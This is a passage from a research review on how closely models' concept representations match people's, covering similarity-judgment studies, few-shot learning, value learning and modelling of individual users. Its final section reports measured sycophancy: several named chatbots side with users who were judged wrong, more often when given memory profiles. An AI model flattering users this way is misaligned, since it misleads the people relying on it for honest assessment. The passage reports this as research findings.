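Measures based on activations can also disagree with measures based on what a model says. Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, compared the two for 48 objects. In the language model Llama 3.1, similarities derived from odd-one-out choices had a correlation of 0.55 with cosine similarities between activations. In Qwen2-VL, which also processes images, the correlation was only 0.38. Choices matched human similarities better than activations did, with correlations of 0.70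 against 0.42 for Qwen2-VL and 0.51 against 0.49 for Llama. Qwen2-VL therefore appears much closer to people than Llama when measured by choices, but slightly further from them when measured by activations.

This does not show that choices are the truer measure, because the similarities for people also came from odd-one-out choices, which gives a choice-based measure of the model an advantage. Still, a weak match between activations and human judgments may mean that cosine similarity missed something the model uses when it answers.

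Two sets of answers from the same model can disagree. Ogg and colleagues found that GPT-4o's ratings of words and its ratings of pictures of the same objects correlated at 0.48 to 0.53. For people, ratings of words correlated at 0.73 with similarities derived from choices about images, although the ratings and choices came from different groups. An earlier study of 30 concepts makes the broader claim in its title, *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023). *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (2025) also describes this difference between people and models, with models' structure varying from task to task. If that is right, a model that matches a user on one task might not match them on another.

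### Measuring, bridging and increasing alignment

Muttenthaler and colleagues divide research on representational alignment by objective. *Measuring* alignment means finding out how similar two representations are, for example with RSA. *Bridging* means mapping both into a common space, so that researchers can compare them feature by feature or combine them. *Increasing* alignment means changing at least one system to make the two more similar.

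Bridging can reveal information in a model that a plain comparison misses. In earlier work, most vision models matched people's similarity judgments poorly at first, but a learned linear transformation of their representations closed much of the gap. A model that records both quietness and cheapness, but gives much more weight to cheapness, could match the user well after such a transformation, though without it the model would still put flat D last.

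Increasing alignment usually requires deliberate work, because more capable models are not automatically better aligned. Muttenthaler and colleagues cite evidence that object-recognition models often match human similarity judgments less closely as their performance improves.

### The same choices from different features

Hana and Karim both removed the shark from one trio, but for different reasons. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) investigated how often people and an image-recognition network make the same choice for different reasons.

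They used VGG-16, a 2014 network that many neuroscientists have compared with human vision. From its activations, they calculated which image it would pick as the odd one out in each of 20 million trios. They then derived an embedding with 70 features from those choices and one with 68 features from 4.7 million human choices. The two sets of similarities correlated at 0.55 by RSA.

Two experts labelled the features without knowing which came from people and which from the network. Most of the features behind people's choices concerned meaning, such as whether an object has to do with food or technology. More of the network's features were visual, such as roundness or greenness, or combined appearance and meaning. Features that looked alike in people and the network could also differ in detail. The network had a feature that seemed to stand for animals, but it gave some animals very low scores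 and scored cages and mesh highly.

To find out which features mattered for a choice, Mahner and colleagues removed them one at a time and recorded how much the predicted choice changed, across 10 million trios. People and the network often made the same choice, but a sizable fraction of these matching choices depended on different features. Counting matching choices would therefore have overstated how much the network shared people's representation.

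VGG-16 learned from images with category labels, and other training may produce a closer match to people. The researchers found the same visual bias in other networks, but it was smaller in CLIP, which learned from images paired with text. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* (2025) reports that networks trained to predict a language model's embeddings matched people's similarity judgments better than networks trained to predict categories. The study suggests that fixed category labels may leave out much of the information people use to judge similarity.

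Du and colleagues looked for features in models that work with language. They collected odd-one-out choices for the THINGS objects from ChatGPT-3.5, which received written descriptions, and from Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which received the images. They kept 66 features for each model to match the 66 that earlier work had found in people.

People and both models shared many features, including ones for animals, food and technology. Several colour and shape features, such as "red", "black" and "tubular", appeared only in people. The models had separate features for narrower categories such as vegetables, headwear and livestock. These models therefore seem to have relied on appearance less than people do, unlike VGG-16, which relied on it more. According to Xinhua (2025), multimodal models matched people's choices better than the other models tested.

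Du and colleagues also report that their models' features correlated with activity in brain areas that respond especially to faces, bodies or places. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) also finds that language models' concepts align with brain activity, and argues that a system can learn much of the structure of human concepts from text alone. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) draws on results like these to propose that models, brains and human judgments share a semantic structure.

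People and models probably share a good deal of structure in how they organise everyday objects. But a correlation with brain activity, like RSA, can be substantial even when important features differ. Such a correlation also concerns which objects people respond to similarly, and those similarities are mostly uncontroversial. Knowing that a model groups cows with goats does not help predict how it would organise an argument about farm subsidies.

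### Broad and fine distinctions

Models match people better on some distinctions than on others. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) built a set of odd-one-out trios to test this for images in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*. Some trios contain objects from three broadly different categories, such as a dog, a fish and a piece of furniture. Others contain three objects from one category, or two from one category and one from another.

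Most of the vision models did poorly on the broad comparisons, with accuracies from 36%, barely better than guessing, to 57%. On fine comparisons within a category, most scored between 46% and 58%, although one older model reached 63%. The models did best at finding the outsider, and several matched people on over 80% of those trios. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are more general models, did about as well as the better vision models or slightly better.

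One classifier placed lizards close to some plants and fruits because the images had similar textures, colours or backgrounds. That does little harm when the task is to name the lizard, but it matters when someone shows the model a lizard as an example of "animal" and expects it to find other animals.

To increase alignment, the researchers then adjusted one large vision model to predict people's THINGS choices and used it as a teacher. The teacher sorted a large collection of photographs into groups and produced similarity judgments for trios drawn from them, far more than people could supply. The researchers then trained other models to reproduce those judgments. These models' accuracy on the broad comparisons rose to between 66% and 69%, and they represented lizards as less similar to fruit and more similar to other animals than before.

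Training also made the models more likely to be uncertain about the trios that people took longer to judge. The researchers measured a model's uncertainty by how evenly its similarities were spread across the three pairs in each trio, and compared this with how long people took to choose. On broad comparisons, the correlation was between −0.01 and 0.18 before training and between 0.48 and 0.51 afterwards. The training also helped models learn new tasks from few examples, an effect that depends on more than the similarity scores.

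Ogg and colleagues found a comparable pattern in language models. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with people's at 0.78 for words in the same category, such as "cow" and "goat", and at 0.60 for words in different categories. The better models rated most pairs from different categories as almost completely unrelated, while people made finer distinctions among them.

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) reach a different conclusion about how items are organised within categories. They compared the embeddings of more than 40 openly available language models with people's ratings from classic psychology experiments. The ratings covered 1,049 items in 34 categories and measured how typical each item was of its category. Most people, for example, think a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin.

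Groups formed from the models' embeddings overlapped well with the human categories, scoring about 0.55 on a scale where chance is 0 and perfect agreement is 1. The typicality test correlated people's typicality ratings with the cosine similarity between an item and its category, such as "robin" and "bird". The correlation was below 0.2 for most models, but BERT, an older and much smaller model, reached 0.38. The layers that best separated the categories were worse at reproducing typicality.

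These results do not necessarily contradict those of Ogg and colleagues. A model can represent a cow as similar to a goat without representing a robin as a typical bird. The studies also used different measures, and Shani and colleagues relied on embeddings without asking the models to rate how typical a robin is. Du and colleagues' comparison suggests that embeddings can miss structure that appears in a model's choices. The low correlations are therefore good evidence that the models' embeddings do not place items around a typical example as people do, but weaker evidence about how the models would rate typicality if asked.

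Shani and colleagues propose that models and people strike a different balance between compression and meaning. They score a way of grouping items by:

L = complexity + β × distortion

*Complexity* is the number of bits of information that an item's group gives about which item it is. If Hana sorts the four animals into two pairs, learning which pair an animal is in halves the possibilities, so the complexity is 1 bit. Putting each animal in its own group gives a complexity of 2 bits, and putting all four together gives 0. *Distortion* is the average squared distance between each item and the centre of its group. Using fewer groups lowers complexity but usually raises distortion, because less similar items are grouped together. β is the weight given to distortion, and the researchers set it to 1.

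Groups derived from the models had lower, more efficient scores than the human categories at every number of groups tested. Shani and colleagues infer that models compress aggressively, while people keep details that are inefficient by this measure but useful for flexible reasoning. However, they measured distortion as squared distance in an embedding space and formed the models' groups with k-means, which is designed to keep those distances small. That probably gives the models' groups an advantage over categories that people formed for other purposes. The scores also had no clear relationship with how well the models did on a standard test of knowledge.

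### The average person

Nearly all of these studies compare a model with an average across people. The human embedding in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025), for example, combines the choices of 12,340 people. Each person judged, on average, about 380 of the 1.06 billion possible trios, far too few to map how one person organises 1,854 objects.

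A model can match people's average ratings without organising concepts the way any one of them does. If a researcher averages Hana's and Karim's ratings, bats and owls are the most similar pair, at 7, while dolphins and sharks tie with dolphins and bats at 5. The averaged ratings correlate at 0.75 with Hana's and 0.57 with Karim's, although the two sets of ratings correlate at −0.11 with each other. A model that reproduced the average exactly would seem reasonably well aligned with both people, but it would mix habitat with kinship, which neither of them does.

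A model can even score as more humanlike than individual people by matching their average judgment. On the broad comparisons in the study of abstraction levels, people agreed with one another 62% of the time, while the specially trained models scored between 66% and 69%. The researchers counted the majority's choice for each trio as correct, so a model that always predicted the majority would score 100%, while any person would score lower because they are sometimes in the minority.

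Ogg and colleagues could examine individuals because each of their eight participants rated every pair. The correlation between two people's ratings ranged from 0.36 to 0.65, with a median of 0.50. GPT-4o's correlation with the group average was 0.74 to 0.76, higher than the correlation between any two people.

Averaging accounts for part of this difference, because it removes quirks that make individuals hard to predict. If every two people correlated at 0.5, one person's ratings would typically correlate at about 0.66 with the average of the other seven, which is the fairer comparison for GPT-4o's score. GPT-4o still did somewhat better than that, but it matched each person much less closely than it matched the average. The best match between any simulated participant and any real one was 0.63, for a run of GPT-4o mini. Many models matched individuals about as well as those individuals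 matched each other.

None of the models matched the group average closely while also reproducing the variability between individuals. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini gave very similar ratings under all 24 names. Some other models, including Gemma 7B, came closer to the human level of disagreement but matched the group average less well. Raising a model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, changed how consistent the runs were but barely affected the match with people.

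A set of simulated participants could disagree with one another exactly as much as people do without any of them organising the objects as a particular user does. To check whether any of them does, researchers need that user's own table.

Psychologists have had tools for comparing how people organise concepts since the 1970s. The 2023 framework by Muttenthaler and colleagues mentions INDSCAL, a method for studying individual differences in similarity judgments. It places the items in a space shared by everyone and estimates how much weight each person gives to each feature. Applied to the animals, it could describe Hana as giving most weight to habitat and Karim to kinship, then show where a model falls between them.

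The main obstacle to measuring one user's representation is the amount of data required. Participants in Ogg and colleagues' study needed three sessions to rate 67 ordinary words, and the researchers regard their sample of eight as small. A measure of one user generally has to use fewer items and draw them from a subject on which that user's representation might differ from other people's.

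## Experiments on what shared representations change

Mapping how one person organises even 67 ordinary words takes several sessions, so it matters whether a model would be more useful if it shared that person's organisation. Researchers test this by comparing models whose representations match people's to different degrees, or by changing a model's representation and measuring the effect.

### The U-shaped relation between alignment and learning

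Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, asked how representational alignment affects *few-shot learning*, or learning a new category from a handful of labelled examples. In their theory, a mismatch between the teacher's and learner's representations acts like noise in the communication between them.

Suppose Hana, who sorts animals by habitat, describes a new animal to Karim, who sorts them by kinship. She can only answer questions such as "Is it more like the shark or the owl?" The animal is a penguin, so Hana answers "the shark". Karim therefore puts the animal among the fish, although in his own representation penguins belong near the owl.

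Let ε be the share of such questions on which the two would give opposite answers. The information that each answer carries, in bits, is:

C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

The number of answers Karim needs is proportional to 1/C.

| Questions on which they disagree | Information per answer | Answers needed, compared with perfect alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 bit | 1 times as many |
| 10% | 0.53 bits | 1.9 times |
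| 25% | 0.19 bits | 5.3 times |
| 50% | 0 bits | No number is enough |
| 75% | 0.19 bits | 5.3 times |
| 90% | 0.53 bits | 1.9 times |
| 100% | 1 bit | 1 times as many |

If they disagree half the time, Hana's answers are no more useful to Karim than coin flips. If they disagree 90% of the time, he can reverse each of her answers and be right 90% of the time, as long as he knows that she usually disagrees with him.

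Labels carry the same kind of information, since calling a photograph a cat implies that it is more like other photographs of cats than photographs of dogs. The theory therefore predicts a U-shaped relationship, in which models whose representations are very like or very unlike people's learn from human labels faster than models in between.

To test this, Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 vision models with over 425,000 similarity judgments from 1,200 people. Each model then learned 100 categories of photographs from between 1 and 80 examples per category. The most aligned models learned best, and the least aligned did better than those in the middle. The same pattern appeared in the models' accuracy on three collections of unusual images:

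| Images | Five most aligned models | Five closest to average | Five least aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs that fool most models | 59.9% | 10.3% | 30.9% |
| Paintings, toys and other renditions | 61.6% | 39.2% | 51.3% |
| Black-and-white sketches | 48.1% | 26.9% | 38.1% |

These groups are small, and the averages aren't adjusted for the models' general accuracy. But when the researchers corrected for accuracy on ordinary photographs, a U-shaped relation between alignment and few-shot learning remained across all 491 models. Alignment accounted for about 20% of the variation in learning from a single example. The relation was weaker for pictures of clothing and weaker still for handwritten digits, which look least like the images used to measure alignment. For photographs that most models misclassify, a straight line fitted the results better than a U-shaped curve.

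This may not be the U that the theory predicts. The theory puts the low point where a model and people disagree on half of all comparisons, but the researchers measured each model's distance from the average of the 491 models. In the theory, poorly aligned models succeed because they reverse people's judgments, for example by treating a cat as more like a lorry than like a dog. Few real models are likely to do that. All the versions of one model, BEiT, had very low alignment but good few-shot learning, probably because they had found useful features that people don't rely on.

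Either way, the result counts against treating alignment as good in itself. Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that high alignment is often sufficient for good learning but not necessary, and that raising alignment from low to moderate could make a model worse. Developers who can't get enough human data to reach a high level might do better not to try raising it. Sucholutsky and Griffiths also argue that a model should match the laws of physics instead on problems that people represent poorly, such as how proteins fold.

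However, the 491 models differ in design, size and training, so comparing them cannot show what would happen to one model as its alignment rose.

### Changing a model's representation

Muttenthaler and colleagues trained vision models to reproduce human-like odd-one-out judgments. They tested the models before and after this training on ten image datasets, giving them one labelled example per category. Accuracy rose in 32 of 40 comparisons, and one model became 2.7 times as accurate at recognising pets. On photographs that most models misclassify, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. These gains do not rule out a U-shaped relationship, in which accuracy falls and then rises as alignment increases, because a before-and-after comparison could have missed the dip.

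The effects of alignment also depend on the method. According to *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025), simple transformations that pull a model towards human similarity judgments make it worse at other tasks. A transformation that also preserves the relations between close neighbours avoids this. In earlier work described in *Beginning with You* (2025), training on human judgments improved counting and image retrieval while largely preserving other abilities.

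Such training also makes models more like one another. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) compared nine models trained with Muttenthaler and colleagues' method to the original versions, and found that eight shared more of their representation with other vision models than the originals did. This could make the models less useful for checking one another.

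People may find aligned models easier to understand. Among the six vision models in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), those that better matched people's broad similarity judgments were easier for people to interpret. The study found no significant relation between interpretability and whether a model relied on the same parts of an image as people did, but with six models it could have detected only a very strong one.

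### Learning what people value

Recognising pets has a correct answer that doesn't depend on the user. A shared representation might matter more when a model has to learn what people value, because then it is learning the human view itself.

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, imagine a household robot that learns from its owner's feedback. If it is penalized for stealing candy, it should also avoid actions the owner would consider similar, without having to try each one. They predicted that the robot's errors would increase steadily the more its judgments of which actions are similar differed from the owner's.

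In the simplest version of their theory, the robot has received scores y₁ and y₂ for two actions and predicts the score of a new one:

prediction = s_new × (y₁ + y₂) / (1 + s_old)

Here s_new is the similarity of the new action to each of the old ones, and s_old is the similarity of the old ones to each other. Suppose the robot received a score of −2 each for stealing candy and stealing a coin. The owner considers these two thefts 0.6 alike and considers stealing a bicycle 0.8 like each of them. A robot with the same similarities predicts −2 for the bicycle. A robot that considers stealing a bicycle only 0.2 like each of the other thefts predicts a mild penalty of −0.5.

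The robot's predictions are least accurate when it misjudges how new actions relate to old ones. If it sets s_new at 0.6 instead of 0.8, its prediction is off by 0.5, compared with about 0.3 if it sets s_old at 0.4 instead of 0.6.

To test the prediction, Wynn and colleagues wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as "Steal a quarter from the store keeper" and "Ask the police officer for directions to get home". They asked 200 people in the United States how similar the actions were. Another 200 people each rated the actions from 0 to 100 on one of ten values, including morality, fairness and loyalty. Twenty people rated the actions on each value, and the researchers averaged their scores.

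They then built simple learning programs, each with a fixed table of similarities from one of 20 language models. At each of 1,000 steps, a program chose one of ten actions and received roughly the average human score for it. It learned from 25 of the actions, then had to choose among the other 25 without further learning. Remembering people's verdicts would not have helped with these new actions, so this part of the test excludes the strategy of the third agent, which repeats the user's ranking of flats.

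*Safe exploration* here meant doing little harm while still learning. The researchers measured it by counting how often a program chose an action that people had scored below 50, though the programs didn't carry out any of the actions on real people.

When choosing among new actions, better-aligned programs chose more moral ones. The correlation between alignment and average morality score was 0.63. As the theory predicts, it rose to 0.77 when the researchers measured alignment only on the similarities between old and new actions. The similarities from the 20 language models correlated with people's at only 0.06 to 0.40, so none of the programs came close to a fully human representation.

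While learning about morality, programs that used people's own similarity judgments averaged 80 out of 100, and about 38 in 1,000 of their choices scored below 50. Programs that judged similarity by the length of the descriptions averaged 44, and 594 in 1,000 of their choices scored below 50. This comparison suggests how large the effect could be, but it is extreme because few people would use text length as a guide to morality.

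The evidence for safe exploration is weaker. For four of the ten values, including morality, better-aligned programs made slightly more bad choices while learning. Wynn and colleagues explain that these programs chose more actions just below the cut-off but far fewer that people considered very bad. That would be safer in practice, but scores of 49 and 2 are counted as equally bad.

In this study's simulations, programs with poor enough alignment did worse than a standard method that ignores similarity. The relation was not U-shaped, perhaps because these programs had to use the similarity table they were given, whereas Karim could learn to reverse Hana's answers.

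Wynn and colleagues present the study as a step towards learning an individual's values, but the scores were averages of 20 people. This seems to matter for difficulty, the exception among the ten values. Better-aligned programs did no better at judging how difficult new actions were, perhaps because difficulty varies so much from person to person.

Nine chat models, including GPT-4o, also played the game directly. Most averaged less than one immoral choice per run, and the correlation between alignment and score was only 0.1. Even models from 2024 could already identify roughly what most people consider moral, so a better-aligned representation had little room to improve their scores. Learning how one unusual user sees things would be a harder test.

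### Inferring goals from a simplified picture

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues argue in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023) that a system can misread what people value if it doesn't know how they see their situation. For example, if someone stands in a bike lane without noticing it, a system that assumes they noticed might wrongly infer that they don't mind being hit by a bicycle.

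In the main example, Alice prefers a bakery's coffee to a fast-food place's. The bakery is in a closed courtyard that can only be reached through an unlocked building. Alice assumes the building is locked, so she buys the fast-food coffee. An observer who assumes she knows the building is unlocked will conclude that she prefers the fast-food coffee.

More observations do not necessarily help. Suppose the bakery also opens onto the street on a third day and Alice goes there, so she has now been to the fast-food place twice and the bakery once. Suppose also that people go to their preferred place 95% of the time when they think they can reach both, and always go to the fast-food place when they think they can reach only that. Before seeing any of her trips, both observers below think she is equally likely to prefer either place.

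The first observer assumes that Alice knows about the door. The probability of her three choices is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.95 ≈ 0.002 if she prefers the bakery and 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 0.045 if she prefers fast food, so this observer is 95% sure that she prefers fast food.

The second observer thinks there is an even chance that she doesn't know. If she doesn't, her first two trips are no evidence of her preference, and the third is strong evidence that she prefers the bakery. Averaged over both possibilities, the probability of her choices is about 0.48 if she prefers the bakery and 0.05 if she prefers fast food. This observer is 91% sure that she prefers the bakery. It has modelled her picture of the street without adopting it, so it could also tell her about the door.

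Rane and colleagues write the second observer's problem as:

P(R, T | choices) ∝ P(choices | R, T) × P(R, T)

R stands for what the person wants, and T stands for how the person thinks the situation works. Standard methods for inferring goals from behaviour assume that T matches how the situation really works, and they estimate only R.

The researchers compared the two approaches in simple mazes with shortcuts that some simulated walkers overlooked. In the hardest case, a walker reached its preferred goal in only one of three mazes. The method that estimated only goals assigned high probability to the wrong goal, while the method that also estimated how the walker represented the maze identified the correct one.

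They also showed the walks to 100 people. In the hardest case, 70% correctly identified the walker's preferred goal, compared with 98% or 99% in the other three cases. The instructions had told them that walkers might not notice the shortcuts, so the experiment shows that people can take this into account when told about it, but it didn't test whether they would think of it unprompted. People's answers had a correlation of 0.97 with the fuller method's answers and 0.76 with the goals-only method's, though both figures come from only four cases.

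In *Concept Alignment* (2024), Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues argue more generally that developers need to align a system's concepts with people's before they can align its values. The mazes support a weaker claim, because if Alice really did prefer fast food, an observer who wrongly assumed she knew about the door would still infer the right preference.

### Teaching people with different representations

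Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching*, tested whether students learn better from a teacher who knows more or from one who sees the material as they do. Simple programs served as teachers for 480 people.

Each student saw a grid of blank squares or stick-figure dinosaurs and had to sort the items into categories. The teacher revealed one labelled example from each category, choosing the item nearest the middle of that category on its own grid. For a misaligned teacher, the researchers shuffled the grid, so an item in the middle of a category for the teacher might be at the edge for the student, who would then be likely to mislabel the items around it.

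Students generally did better with better-aligned teachers. They did about as well with a teacher that made no errors but had an alignment of 0.3 as with one that mislabelled 40% of items but had an alignment of 0.8. The benefit of alignment was less clear when the categories ran in columns, because many students expected some other arrangement.

The comparison with error-prone teachers is partly simulated. Every student had a teacher that made no mistakes, and the researchers added errors afterwards by changing the answer key. A student who noticed real mistakes might stop trusting the teacher. The students' own grids were also never shuffled, so the categories always formed neat blocks or columns, and matching the student was bound to help. The experiment does not show whether matching helps when the student's way of structuring the problem is flawed, as with a child who pictures the body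 without working lungs.

The researchers also simulated teachers that adapted to their students by predicting how each would interpret an example. This worked well for one student, but the benefit fell quickly as classes grew, because one set of examples had to suit everyone. Matching students to teachers by both alignment and accuracy gave only a small improvement. In one simulated school, students' average accuracy was 38%, compared with 37% when everyone had the most accurate teacher and 33% with randomly assigned teachers.

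The teacher had only one turn, so students could not say that an example had confused them. The other experiments also used fixed sets of images, actions or mazes, and none let a person and a model discuss the problem. In a conversation, Alice could mention that she thought the building was locked, and a model could ask whether she had tried the door. She could also say that she likes fast food, and the model could then repeat that judgment.

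## Studies that compare a model with one particular user

Psychologists have developed ways to draw up a table of similarities for one person's political beliefs.

### How one person connects political beliefs

Most research on belief systems surveys many people once and calculates which attitudes tend to go together. Suppose that of 100 people surveyed, 40 support both gun control and abortion rights, 40 oppose both, 10 support only gun control and 10 support only abortion rights. The correlation between the two attitudes is then 0.6. That describes the group, but Ines, who supports both, may see no connection between them. She might favour gun control because of a shooting in her town, and abortion rights because of her work as a nurse.

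*Measuring the Belief System of a Person* (Brandt, 2022) addresses this problem with the *conceptual similarity task*, in which people judge how alike political views are. In a Niskanen Center interview, *How we connect our political beliefs*, Brandt and his host discuss asking either how people in general connect the views or how the respondent does. Only the second question would show how Ines connects them. Ten views make 45 pairs, few enough for one person to rate. A researcher could then have a model rate the same pairs and correlate the two sets of ratings, as in RSA.

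Comparing the wording of views can't replace asking people what they think, because views can be linked without sounding alike. *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?* (2025) points out that gun control and reproductive rights have nothing in common on the surface. It also cites research that linked people's intentions to get vaccinated with their beliefs about natural and artificial things, and about the role of "balance" in health. A model that relied only on similarity between sentences would miss such links.

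Another method, the triads task, shows a person three concepts at a time and uses their judgments of similarity and difference to score each pair. *Assessing complex belief structures with the triads task* reports that 56 people's scores were fairly stable over two weeks, with an average correlation of 0.78 between each person's first and second results. By that standard, a model whose table correlated with Ines's at 0.78 would match her about as well as her own answers from two weeks earlier.

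Researchers who compare language models with individual users have mostly collected judgments instead, such as placements on a scale, predictions or ratings.

### Placing a cue on a scale

*TUX* (Li, Min and colleagues, 2026) adapts the party game Wavelength. A player sees a scale with opposite ends, such as "stressful" and "thrilling", and marks where a cue, such as "bungee jumping", belongs on it. In the study, 241 people in the United States did this after answering a questionnaire about their personality and how they make decisions.

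Their other players were 200 *agents*, language models that answered as invented people. For each agent, the researchers started with details such as age, education and work, then had the model answer 45 interview questions in character. A program stored the answers as memories and retrieved the relevant ones for each cue. The researchers ran all 200 profiles on four small open models.

Their Tacit Understanding Index (TUX) averages the similarity between a person's and an agent's placements. With placements running from 0 to 1, the similarity on one cue is:

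similarity = 1 − |person's placement − agent's placement|

If Ines places bungee jumping at 0.8 and an agent places it at 0.6, their similarity is 0.8. The main version of the index uses six core cues, including a large party, a weekend trip and a coworker who takes credit for your idea.

Li and colleagues then paired each person with the agent whose questionnaire answers were closest. These pairs scored 0.667 on average, compared with 0.651 for the same people and all the agents. Two players who placed every marker at random would also average 0.667, so the scores are useful only for comparison with each other. The effect size (d_z), which is the average difference divided by its standard deviation across people, was 0.27. If the differences follow a bell curve, about six people in ten were closer to their matched agent than to agents in general.

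That result is for Qwen3-14B, which the researchers made their main model partly because it showed the largest difference. For the other three models, the effect size was between 0.13 and 0.19. Qwen's average difference across the six cues was 1.6 points on a 100-point scale, and about three quarters of it came from one cue, bungee jumping. On that cue, the matched agents were 7.6 points closer to people than agents in general were.

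The study does rule out echoing, because the researchers built the agents independently of the participants and no agent saw a participant's answers.

Li and colleagues also describe the index as a measure of "representational calibration", but the placements are judgments. Ines might find bungee jumping stressful because she is afraid of heights, while her agent's profile makes it stressful because strangers would be watching. Both could place the cue at 0.1. A cue such as "bungee jumping with nobody around" would distinguish them, because it should change the agent's placement but not hers. Until someone runs a test of this kind, the index is better evidence of similar judgments than of a shared representation.

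Two other features make the scores harder to interpret. People had to guess where a like-minded peer would put the marker, while agents answered for themselves. Confidence was also the strongest predictor of a person's score, ahead of any personality trait. More confident people tended to make more extreme placements, which agreed less with the agents', so the index partly measures how extreme a person's placements are.

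### Whether models are varied enough to match one user

Matching people with agents on personality can only help if agents with different personalities answer differently. Li and colleagues found that matching made more difference on cues where the agents' placements varied more, while variation in people's placements had no clear effect.

Similarity ratings of everyday objects had already shown that models struggle to reproduce the differences between individuals. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) studied this problem by using language models to simulate groups of people in two domains with extensive human data. It compared how much each simulated individual varied with how much the whole group varied. A group's answers can be widely spread because each simulated person answers differently every time, which may be only noise, or because each answers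 consistently but differently from the others, which means the group contains different ways of understanding the concept.

No model reached human-like diversity. Models trained on feedback from people or from other AI systems were generally less diverse than models only fine-tuned to follow instructions.

This suggests that preference training has a drawback for users like Ines. If training narrows the range of ways a model organises a concept, a short profile may not be enough to make it use an unusual one. However, the models date from 2024 or earlier, and the study tested simulated groups. A much longer description of one person might still be enough.

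### Predicting a person from a description

Gulaya tested such descriptions in *Beyond Recall* (2026). He wants to measure *representational accuracy*, his term for how faithfully a system's model of a person captures the way that person interprets facts and experiences. A system can store the fact that Ines is a nurse without representing how her work affects her view of a new law.

Gulaya used the autobiographies of 14 historical figures, including Saint Augustine and the Jamaican-born nurse Mary Seacole. He split each book in half. From one half, a series of language models extracted facts and condensed the author's habits of reasoning into a description of about 7,000 tokens, or 5,000 words. One such habit was "spiritual integrity over social cost". Questions drawn from the other half asked how the author would respond to a situation, and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered them with or without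 the description. Five language models then compared each answer with what the author had written, on this scale:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | The model refuses or is off the subject |
| 2 | The prediction is wrong |
| 3 | The prediction is in the right domain but has the wrong outcome |
| 4 | The general direction is right |
| 5 | The specific outcome is right |

Claude had little prior information about nine of the authors and averaged 2 or lower on each of them without any context. For these nine, the description raised the average score by 0.68. Half of the actual book raised it by 0.91 but was about 25 times as long as the description. The description and all the extracted facts together raised it by 0.89, but the average was still below 3.

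Part of the gain came from the model answering more often. Refusals made up 93% of the replies that scored 1, and the description and the facts together cut the share of hedged replies from 41.2% to 0.4%. If a model makes a wrong prediction instead of refusing, its score rises from 1 to 2 even though it predicts the person no better.

To check that the content of the description mattered, Gulaya also gave the model descriptions of the wrong author. The right descriptions raised the score by 0.35, randomly chosen wrong ones raised it by 0.15, and deliberately mismatched ones lowered it by 0.25. So some of the benefit comes from the right person's habits of reasoning, but randomly chosen wrong descriptions gave over 40% of the benefit.

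When given deliberately mismatched descriptions, the model hedged or pointed out the mismatch in 60.6% of replies, so it did not simply accept every profile it received. Sycophancy also has little opportunity to affect the results, because the correct answers come from text that the model was not given in the experiment.

This tests whether a system can model how a person thinks, not whether it adopts that way of thinking. Like the comparison of flats, it depends on the choice of cases. When the new situation is quite unlike those the description was based on, a correct prediction is better evidence that the description captured how the person thinks.

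The results are preliminary. Language models wrote the descriptions, questions and answers and scored the answers, with no check by human judges. Gulaya also develops the software that he tested. When he produced three new descriptions of Augustine from the same facts, two of them reversed the small benefit he had found. Both halves of an autobiography also present the author as he or she wished to appear. Gulaya names a study with living users as the most important next step.

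### Two weeks of conversation with 38 users

Jain and colleagues asked 38 students at US colleges to use a chatbot based on GPT 4.1 Mini for two weeks instead of their usual ones. Each student asked about 90 questions, on subjects such as coursework, health, cooking and careers. The researchers then tested how these conversations changed models' answers to new questions.

To measure agreement sycophancy, the researchers took ten stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. In all ten, the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong. Five models responded to each story with no context, with a student's conversations, or with a *memory profile*, a summary of the student that a language model had extracted from the conversations. The researchers counted a response as sycophantic only if it did not even suggest that the user had done anything wrong.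 GPT-4o classified the responses and agreed with the majority of three human judges 81.5% of the time.

The changes below are in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic with no context | Change with the user's conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
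| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

Adding a memory profile raised the share of cases in which Gemini sided with the user from under a third to about three quarters. Memory profiles were much shorter than the conversations but usually had a larger effect. The researchers suspect that the accompanying instructions to personalise mattered more than the profiles' contents.

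Knowledge of the user does not seem to explain the increase. When the researchers gave the models conversations generated by ChatGPT that contained nothing about the student, agreement sycophancy still rose by 15 points for Llama, 9 for Gemini and 5 for GPT 4.1 Mini. Llama's figures are less reliable because it produced gibberish with many of the contexts, which the researchers had to leave out. For the two models that the students rated, the accuracy of the model's inferences about their personality made no significant difference either.

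Perspective sycophancy did depend on what the model knew about the user. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each explained a policy that the US government could adopt on subjects such as immigration, healthcare and taxes, once with the student's conversations and once without them. Without knowing which explanation was which, the students rated how similar each was to their own political views, from 1 to 4. They also rated how accurately the model had guessed their politics.

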